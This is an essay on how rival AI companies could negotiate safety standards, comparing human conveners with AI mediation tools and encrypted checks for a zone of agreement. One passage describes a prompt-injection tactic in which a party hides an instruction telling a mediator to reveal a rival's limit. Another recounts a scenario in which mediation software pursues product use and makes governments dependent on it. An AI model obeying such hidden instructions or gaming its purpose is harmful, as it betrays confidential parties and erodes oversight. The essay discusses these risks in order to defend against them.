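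No neutral party took part in this exchange. One competitor wrote the proposal and the others responded in public, where they had reason to worry about how they looked. On 18 September a group of AI subscribers filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming that the essay and the endorsements were part of an unlawful agreement to slow down. The claim may fail, because praising an idea is not the same as agreeing to carry it out. But a court in a case like this could order a chair to hand over her notes, so she should warn the companies before they confide in her.

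### The private plan for a standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had begun talking before Amodei's essay appeared. Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* traces the talks to an essay by Hassabis in July. He proposed an industry-funded, government-supervised body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers.

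The White House drafted an order to create a regulator of this kind, but the plan stalled after Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed new rules. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first, according to 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. By late September the companies were planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI with no government oversight, which they hoped to launch by early 2027. It would, among other tasks, set standards for testing and incident reports and certify auditors, but Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that nobody had specified its enforcement powers. Most of these details come from unnamed sources, although OpenAI has confirmed the talks.

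The companies convened these talks themselves, and their working group was designing the body. The group had discussed outsiders as possible leaders, including the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, but hadn't approached everyone on its list. An outsider might be more useful earlier, as chair of the negotiations, because the founders will make some of the hardest choices before the body exists, including which models count as "frontier". The group didn't expect the first evaluations to cover Meta or many developers of open models, and some people in the industry feared that such developers would have little say in the standards.

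### The White House accord and the Paris call

President Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson called AI company leaders to the White House, where Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on 29 September. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and has no legal force.

Trump was not a neutral convener. Two weeks earlier he had called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). But he got Meta and Nvidia to sign, even though their chief executives had resisted the earlier plan for a regulator. The mild terms made signing easy, and few companies want to refuse a president in public.

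King Charles had also brought AI leaders together that month, at Dumfries House in Scotland, and urged them to establish controls. Like a classic facilitator, he had no commercial stake and no power over them, but the meeting doesn't seem to have produced a common text.

In November ten companies and six governments backed a "Paris call for AI safety and security". The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed. Cohere, a Canadian developer, signed alongside OpenAI and Anthropic, two months after its chief executive accused the leading American companies of forming a cartel. Cohere may be willing to accept common rules if its larger rivals don't write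 them alone.

### Who could convene the companies?

| Convener | Who pays | Independence | Ability to keep secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Frontier Model Forum** | Member companies | Low | Members already share sensitive technical information through it |
| **Nonprofit body** | Mostly donors | Varies; campaigners have positions of their own | Often a small staff; courts can demand its files |
| **Government institute** | Taxpayers | Independent of companies, but not of its government | Secure systems and legal protection for trade secrets |
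| **Outside evaluator** | Donors or developers | Weak if a developer chooses and pays it | Used to confidential work, but knows a lot about each company |

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, which makes the forum a natural place to share technical warnings. It would be a poor chair for a dispute between a member and an outsider, because its members fund it.

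A nonprofit's files can be subpoenaed. In 2025, during its legal battle with Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed the nonprofit Encode AI for some of the group's communications. A nonprofit that campaigns for regulation would also struggle to persuade a sceptical company that it was neutral.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's testing body, began without authorisation from Congress. A draft bill would authorise the Center and provide it with up to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Until Congress acts, a new administration could easily change the Center's role. A developer may also hesitate to admit a weakness to officials whose colleagues could regulate the company.

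Evaluators have the technical knowledge a chair needs. But Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, object that evaluators can't reassure a rival if the companies they judge engage them and set the thresholds. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would partly address this by having the government license independent assessors. At the start of December, its Democratic sponsor was still rewriting it, and her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

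None of the four is ideal alone. An outside chair could borrow technical staff from an evaluator, but would also need her own lawyer and neutral premises. Foundations could fund her, or each company could pay several years of its share in advance, so that no company could cut off the money after a proposal it disliked.

### Could safety talks protect the largest companies?

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulations and an exemption from competition law. He fears they want barriers against challengers. One of the Chamber's experts pointed to a long history of industries using safety to justify standards that reduced competition.

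A rule can have this effect even if nobody intends it. Suppose an outside review costs $2 million per model. That is 20% of annual revenue for a start-up that earns $10 million, but 0.01% for a developer that earns $20 billion, so the large companies at the talks might sincerely consider the cost trivial.

Mondaq recommends defining the collaboration narrowly, limiting exchanges of sensitive information and letting each company make its own decisions. It also advises companies to check whether the arrangement would exclude anyone. For a testing standard, the chair could base a developer's duties on what its model can do, so that a small developer with a harmless product avoids most of the cost. She could also give the standard an expiry date.

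Private consultations can include more companies than a closed meeting of three, because a chair can see thirty developers one at a time. Small developers and makers of open models could each meet the chair privately. They and the public would still need to see the draft early enough to object.

Publishing a draft for comment lets outsiders criticise the terms, but only after the companies have chosen the subject. Landemore and Tang would go further and ask a citizens' assembly, independent of companies and governments, to help decide how fast AI should advance. Its members could weigh risks and benefits that developers have little reason to consider. They would still depend on experts to tell them what the models can do, and the companies would have to give those experts access.

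## Using software as the confidential go-between

Every convener available to rival AI companies has its own interests or files that a court could demand. Software might avoid some of these problems, and it can talk to thirty developers at once. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, could interview each party before the talks or mediate during them. A much simpler program could compare the parties' limits in scrambled form and reveal only whether they overlap.

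### Interviewing the parties beforehand

Mediators often skip the private conversations that should come before a first joint session. Bergen and Kraus (2026), in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, cite a survey of more than 1,000 mediators in which 34% went without them in civil cases and 61% in family cases. They built a system to hold these conversations, with four modules that all run on OpenAI's GPT-4o model:

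- The first talks with the party, moving from small talk to priorities, possible trade-offs and the other side's point of view.
- Another estimates 11 things about the party, such as what it cares about most and how competitive it is.
- A critic reads each message before the party sees it and can send it back for rewriting.
- The last writes a report for the human mediator.

In the first study, 38 students prepared for a dispute with two imaginary flatmates over chores, guests and quiet hours. Twenty of them talked to the software for eight to ten minutes, and the other 18 talked to a human mediator. Both groups gained trust in their mediator and confidence that everyone could do well. The software estimated the students' preferences more accurately than the human mediators did. Its root-mean-square error, a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large mistakes, was 0.61, compared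 with 0.95 for the human mediators.

But the software was too agreeable. It affirmed what the student had said in 36.6% of its messages, compared with 18.9% for humans. Students who talked to it came to rate the three issues as slightly more important, while those who talked to a human came to rate them as less important. If software kept telling Alder's policy chief that 30 days was a reasonable limit, she might become harder to move.

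The critic had rejected only 2.6% of messages, because each compliment looked harmless by itself. For a second study, with 22 students, Bergen and Kraus made the critic stricter and told the software to challenge vague answers and ask what the student would do if the plan failed. The share of affirming messages fell to 16.8%. Students still became more confident about negotiating, but the increase in their trust was no longer statistically significant.

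None of the students went on to negotiate, so the studies don't show whether the interviews lead to better deals. Unlike Alder, the students also had no reason to mislead the mediator. The software was instructed not to mention that it was an AI unless a student asked. A chair who didn't tell a government that it was talking to an AI would probably lose the government's trust when it found out.

Software like this could still help a chair who has many parties to consult, because it could interview them all on the same morning. Each interview would use only one party's answers, so it couldn't reveal another's. For the same reason, the software couldn't find trades between the parties, and the chair would have to find them from the reports.

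### Writing a text for a group

In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind introduced the Habermas Machine, which they named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It works much like the single-text procedure. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) explains the steps:

1. Each member of a group writes an opinion on a public question.
2. A language model writes a number of possible group statements, for example 32.
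3. A second model predicts how each member would rank them, and the software uses these predictions to hold a simulated election.
4. The members rank the leading statements and criticise the winner, and the software revises it.

*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that researchers tested the software on 5,734 UK residents, who rated its statements clearer, fairer and more informative than those of human mediators. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that just over 56% preferred the software's statements. The revised statements also included criticisms from the minority.

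These groups were looking for wording they could agree with, and it didn't commit them to any action. Alder's board might like a statement about careful testing and still refuse to wait 60 days. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) also points out that the system infers members' preferences rather than asking for them directly. A negotiator who knew this could exaggerate her written opinion to pull the text towards her side.

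Critics also object to the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* describes Volpe's argument that software designed to maximise agreement may conflict with free deliberation, and that Habermas himself did not think debate should aim at consensus. Palomo Hernández argues that choosing the training data and a method for combining opinions builds in a view of what deliberation is for. In a negotiation, whoever chose how to count the predicted rankings would have power like that of a chair who decides the order of votes.

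The Habermas Machine still requires participants to read drafts, write comments and come back for the next round. Later projects have tried to save them time. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. A diplomat could hardly let such a representative make a concession, though it might identify the drafts that deserve her attention. Some people may not want to take part at all. In a survey reported in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, 1,850 Germans were less willing to join a deliberation if AI ran it.

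### Mediating while the parties argue

*PROMEDIATE* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested software mediators in longer talks with several parties and issues. The six cases came from Harvard teaching materials and included talks over the price of a new drug. But the parties were software too, all played by the model Claude Sonnet 4, which followed a list of preferences and sometimes a negotiating style.

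The mediator ran on GPT-4.1 and came in two versions. The basic version had simple instructions about when and how to speak. The "social" version looked for misunderstandings, anger, faulty reasoning and failures to communicate, then chose a strategy to deal with them. After every turn, GPT-4.1 also scored how much each pair of parties agreed. The table shows how many percentage points agreement rose between the first ten turns and the last ten.

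| How the parties behaved | No mediator | Basic mediator | Social mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating | 18.7 | 20.1 | 22.6 |
| Avoiding difficult topics | 17.5 | 14.3 | 13.3 |
| No set style | 11.4 | 10.9 | 11.4 |
| Competing | 6.8 | 7.0 | 10.7 |

The social mediator clearly helped when the parties were competing, which is probably the closest of these styles to talks between rival developers. But when the parties avoided difficult topics, agreement rose less with either mediator than with none. Liu and colleagues suggest that frequent interventions can disrupt an agreement that is already forming. Each figure is an average of only 30 conversations, so chance may explain the smaller differences.

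Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rate how intelligent each intervention was. The ratings were almost uncorrelated (0.01) with whether agreement then began to rise faster. A chair who judged a software mediator by how sensible it sounded could therefore choose a poor one.

In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) paid 164 American crowd workers to play an online seller in a dispute over a basketball jersey. GPT-4o always played the buyer, who wanted a refund. The two sides could also bargain over apologies and the bad reviews they had written about each other.

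Fifty-five sellers had an AI mediator, 50 had another crowd worker as mediator and 59 had none. The AI mediator used two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5. After each message, the smaller one rated from one to ten whether the mediator should step in, and the larger one wrote to the parties if the rating was above seven.

| | AI mediator | Human mediator | No mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes that ended in a walk-out | 47% | 58% | 54% |
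| Share of opportunities in which the mediator suggested a trade-off | 0.38 | 0.07 | n/a |

The differences in walk-outs could easily be due to chance, unlike the difference in trade-offs. In one dispute, the AI proposed that the buyer return the jersey for a full refund and that both sides post neutral updates to their reviews. A human mediator wrote only that both sides would "have to make some compromises".

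To measure the value of a settlement, Hale and Gratch asked each seller to divide 100 points among the issues, and gave GPT-4o a fixed division for the buyer. Each side scored the points for whatever it won, or zero after a walk-out. The AI's advantage over human mediators grew as the two sides' priorities diverged, which is when trade-offs are worth most. This pattern was statistically significant for the sellers' scores, narrowly missed the usual threshold for the combined score (p = 0.056), and was not significant for the buyer's score.

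The AI also seemed to calm people. Negative emotion in the sellers' messages, rated from 0 to 1, fell from 0.24 to 0.18 after the AI spoke but did not change significantly after a human mediator spoke. A language model produced these ratings, which matched human judgements of anger only moderately well.

The human mediators were untrained, so a professional might have done better. More importantly for a confidential chair, every mediator could see both sides' points, so the AI didn't have to discover that the buyer cared most about the refund, the kind of information Alder and Birch would hide. Sellers' priorities also shifted, with a correlation of only 0.58 between the points they gave before and after the dispute. A mediator would need to ask about priorities again during the talks even if everyone was honest.

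### Checking for a deal without revealing limits

Before they spend months negotiating, Alder and Birch may want to know only whether a deal is possible. *Curiosity-Aware Bargaining* (2016) describes the obvious method, in which a trusted third party collects each side's limit and lets the bargaining start only if the limits overlap. Secure multi-party computation makes the same check without the third party. The parties follow a series of steps that computes a joint result from their inputs without seeing each other's inputs.

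A simplified version of a protocol in *Privacy and Data Balkanization* (2020) shows how software can act as a confidential go-between. Alder would accept at most 75 days of safety review, and Birch would accept no fewer than 45. They agree to consider only multiples of 15 up to 90. Birch lists every length from its minimum upwards, which gives 45, 60, 75 and 90. A zone of agreement exists if Alder's maximum is on that list.

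Each company chooses a secret key, here 3 for Alder and 7 for Birch. To scramble a number, a company raises it to the power of its key, divides the result by 101 and keeps the remainder.

1. Alder scrambles 75 and gets 99, which it sends to Birch. Birch scrambles the 99 with its own key, gets 74 and sends that back.
2. Birch scrambles every number on its list, shuffles them and sends them to Alder. The 75 on the list has become 98.
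3. Alder scrambles each of these numbers with its own key. The 98 becomes 74.
4. Alder finds 74 in both results, so its maximum is on Birch's list and a deal is possible.

The method works because the order of scrambling makes no difference, since (75³)⁷ equals (75⁷)³. The shuffling stops Alder from working out Birch's minimum from the position of the match. Birch would also add dummy numbers, because the length of the list could reveal Birch's minimum. If there were no match, the companies would learn only that their limits didn't overlap.

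With numbers this small, either company could find the other's key by trying every possible key, so a real system would use numbers hundreds of digits long. It would also need protection against a company that skipped a step or misreported the result.

Checks of this kind can be fast. *Device-Native Autonomous Agents for Privacy-Preserving Negotiations* (2026) reports that a check between a buyer's program and a seller's took about an eighth of a second on a high-end device. The check raised the success rate by 8% by ending hopeless negotiations early.

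AI rules are harder because they involve several issues at once. Alder might accept 90 days if the testers' reports stayed confidential, and a check on the number of days alone would miss that deal. To include both issues, each company would first have to turn its preferences into points. A paper in the *Proceedings of the 20th International Conference on Knowledge, Information and Creativity Support* (2025) identified only one earlier study that had protected privacy in bargaining over several issues. It is still unclear how much computing this would need with many parties.

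Another option is sealed hardware. Some chips can run a program in a protected area that even the computer's owner can't read. The chip also produces a signed fingerprint of the program, so Alder can confirm that it is the one both companies approved before sending its limit. *Device-Native Autonomous Agents* uses such fingerprints and checks them against a public registry. Sealed hardware can run programs too large for secure computation to handle easily. But the parties have to trust the chip's maker, and China might not want to enter its limits into an American chip. Researchers have also repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from these chips.

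### Why a secret input can still be a lie

Encryption protects the number Alder enters, whether or not it is true. Suppose Alder thinks Birch's minimum is equally likely to be 30, 45, 60 or 75 days, and expects Birch to enter it honestly. After the check, Alder can make one final offer. Each day below 75 is worth one point to Alder.

If Alder enters its true limit of 75, it always gets a "yes" and learns nothing. Its best offer is then 45 days, which Birch would accept half the time, so Alder gains 15 points on average. If Alder enters 45 instead and gets a "yes", it knows that Birch will accept 45, and it gains 30 points. If it gets a "no", it knows that Birch's minimum is 60 or 75, so it offers 60 and gains 15 points half the time.

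| What Alder enters | Average gain if it can still make an offer after a "no" | Average gain if a "no" ends the talks |
|---|---|---|
| 75 days (the truth) | 15 | 15 |
| 45 days | 18.75 | 15 |

Alder gains by lying only if the talks can continue after a "no", because it can then use the check to find out about Birch at no risk. The companies therefore need a rule about what happens after the check as well as a way to keep their inputs secret.

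The same is true if the program also proposes the terms. If it picks the midpoint of the two limits, Alder can still shorten the review by understating its own limit. *Ransomware Negotiation* (2025), which designs a way for a hacker and a victim to settle on a ransom, handles honesty and secrecy separately. It first works out a payment rule under which both sides do best by being honest, then uses encryption to apply the rule in secret. Encryption doesn't remove the constraint in Myerson and Satterthwaite's result, so such a rule must sometimes reject a deal that would have benefited both sides.

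Secrecy can even make lying safer. A chair who notices that Alder's answers have changed can ask why, but if software hides Alder's inputs from everyone, nobody can question them.

### Committing the machine to a rule

When a party's strength is hidden, the best rule for a mediator sometimes requires quitting, and the parties may doubt that a human chair would quit. A short computer program can follow such a rule exactly, and both sides can read the program in advance.

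But a program can't stop Alder and Birch from calling each other an hour after it quits. If they expect to do that, the prospect of it quitting won't make them honest. Publishing the program's rule isn't enough either, since many weak players in the 2020 laboratory experiment lied to the computer even though they could see its rule.

A language model is a poor choice for applying a fixed rule, because it can respond differently to the same question and nobody can predict what it will do by reading its billions of parameters. It would be safer to have the language model ask questions and explain the procedure, and have a short program apply the rule. Each party could then check its own number before the number went into the program, in case the language model had misinterpreted an answer.

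### Who controls the machine?

The parties may try to manipulate a software mediator. MIT Sloan (2026) reports that in a competition between negotiating AI agents, prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that a model reads) could be highly effective. Alder might bury a line in a technical annex telling the mediator to reveal Birch's limit. The best protection is to give the software that talks to Alder no access to Birch's answers.

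The software's maker can also influence how it mediates. At a discussion summarised by Harvard's Belfer Center, a speaker warned that technology companies may inadvertently build their own interests into mediation tools. In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) imagine a company whose software helps governments negotiate treaties. The company trains it to increase use of the product, so it learns to settle small disputes in ways that please the staff involved. Meanwhile, the agreements become so complicated that governments can't manage them without the software. A real mediation company could easily make the same mistake, because use is much easier to measure than the quality of a treaty.

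Governments may prefer tools that favour them. In November 2026 the Russian envoy Kirill Dmitriev said that AI can draft a diplomatic agreement and suggest how it might better reflect Russia's position, according to Gândul's Romanian report *Emisarul de pace al lui Putin, Kirill Dmitriev, mizează pe inteligența artificială*. That is reasonable for a tool that advises one side, but other governments would be unlikely to accept the same tool as a mediator.

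In talks over AI safety, the company that made the mediator may also be a party to the negotiations. Bergen and Kraus used OpenAI's models, as did Hale and Gratch. Liu and colleagues used models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine. All three companies would be parties to any serious agreement among developers. If Alder had made the mediator, Birch would worry about whose side the software had learned to favour and who could read the conversation.

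Running an openly available model on the chair's own computers would keep the conversations away from its maker, but it wouldn't remove any bias the model acquired in training. The chair could check for bias by giving the model the same dispute twice, with the companies' names swapped. If the proposed length changed, the model would be favouring one of them. She could also compare proposals from rival makers' models. A presentation at UNCITRAL (2026), the UN's trade-law body, describes a mediation tool called MAIA that uses several model providers for a similar reason. It runs on private servers and deletes its data after five minutes of inactivity. The presentation also mentions the International Bar Association's voluntary guidelines on AI in mediation, issued in June 2025.

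### How close have the trials come to diplomacy?

The experiments suggest that language models are good at spotting trade-offs once they know what people want, but provide much less evidence about whether a government would tell them. A student preparing to negotiate with imaginary flatmates can change her mind without asking anyone, and the crowd workers in the jersey dispute could earn a bonus of at most $3 and never had to deal with the buyer again. A diplomat, however, follows instructions from her government, will probably meet the same opponents next year, and could do lasting harm if her negotiating limits leaked.

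The closest trial took place in Bonn in July 2025, when climate negotiators from nine African countries used an AI tool to set out their priorities and find common ground. The World Economic Forum's *How AI helps diplomats scale inclusion in global climate negotiations* (2025) reports that 91% of them discovered something they would otherwise have missed, and that coordination took 60% less time. The founders of the start-up behind the tool wrote the article, which relies on participants' feedback and mentions no comparison group. The negotiators were also potential allies preparing a shared position, so they had much less to hide from each other than opponents would.

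Other projects advise one side or consult the public:

- AGNES's *ClimateAction-AI* interprets draft texts for African climate negotiators and suggests what they could say.
- A simulator from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, drafts possible peace deals for Ukraine and estimates how acceptable each side would find them. It draws on 374 past agreements, according to UNIAN, a Ukrainian news agency, citing The Economist.
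- In Libya in 2020, the UN used a platform called Remesh to collect the opinions of thousands of citizens, as a Bloomberg column on Investor.bg recounts.
- *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes work with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders on the same platform.

In none of these projects did opposing governments trust software with the worst terms they would accept.

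Professional mediators are cautious about AI. In *AI and the Future of Mediation*, Atalan, Jensen and Reynolds report on a CSIS workshop with more than 45 mediators and technology experts, whose main worries included trust, confidentiality and misrepresentation. The paper recommends that human mediators stay in control and that the first pilot be a tool for simulating scenarios. IFIT, an organisation that works on peace negotiations, tested six leading models in 2025 and found that they gave dangerous advice on conflicts without first asking basic questions about the situation, though newer models may do better.

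Two governments could start with the encrypted check, without language models. The United States and China could use it on the deadline for reporting a serious AI incident. One would enter, in hours, the longest deadline it could accept, and the other would enter the shortest. They would agree beforehand to run the check only once. A leak would do little damage, and if the result was "yes", they would know that the deadline was worth negotiating.
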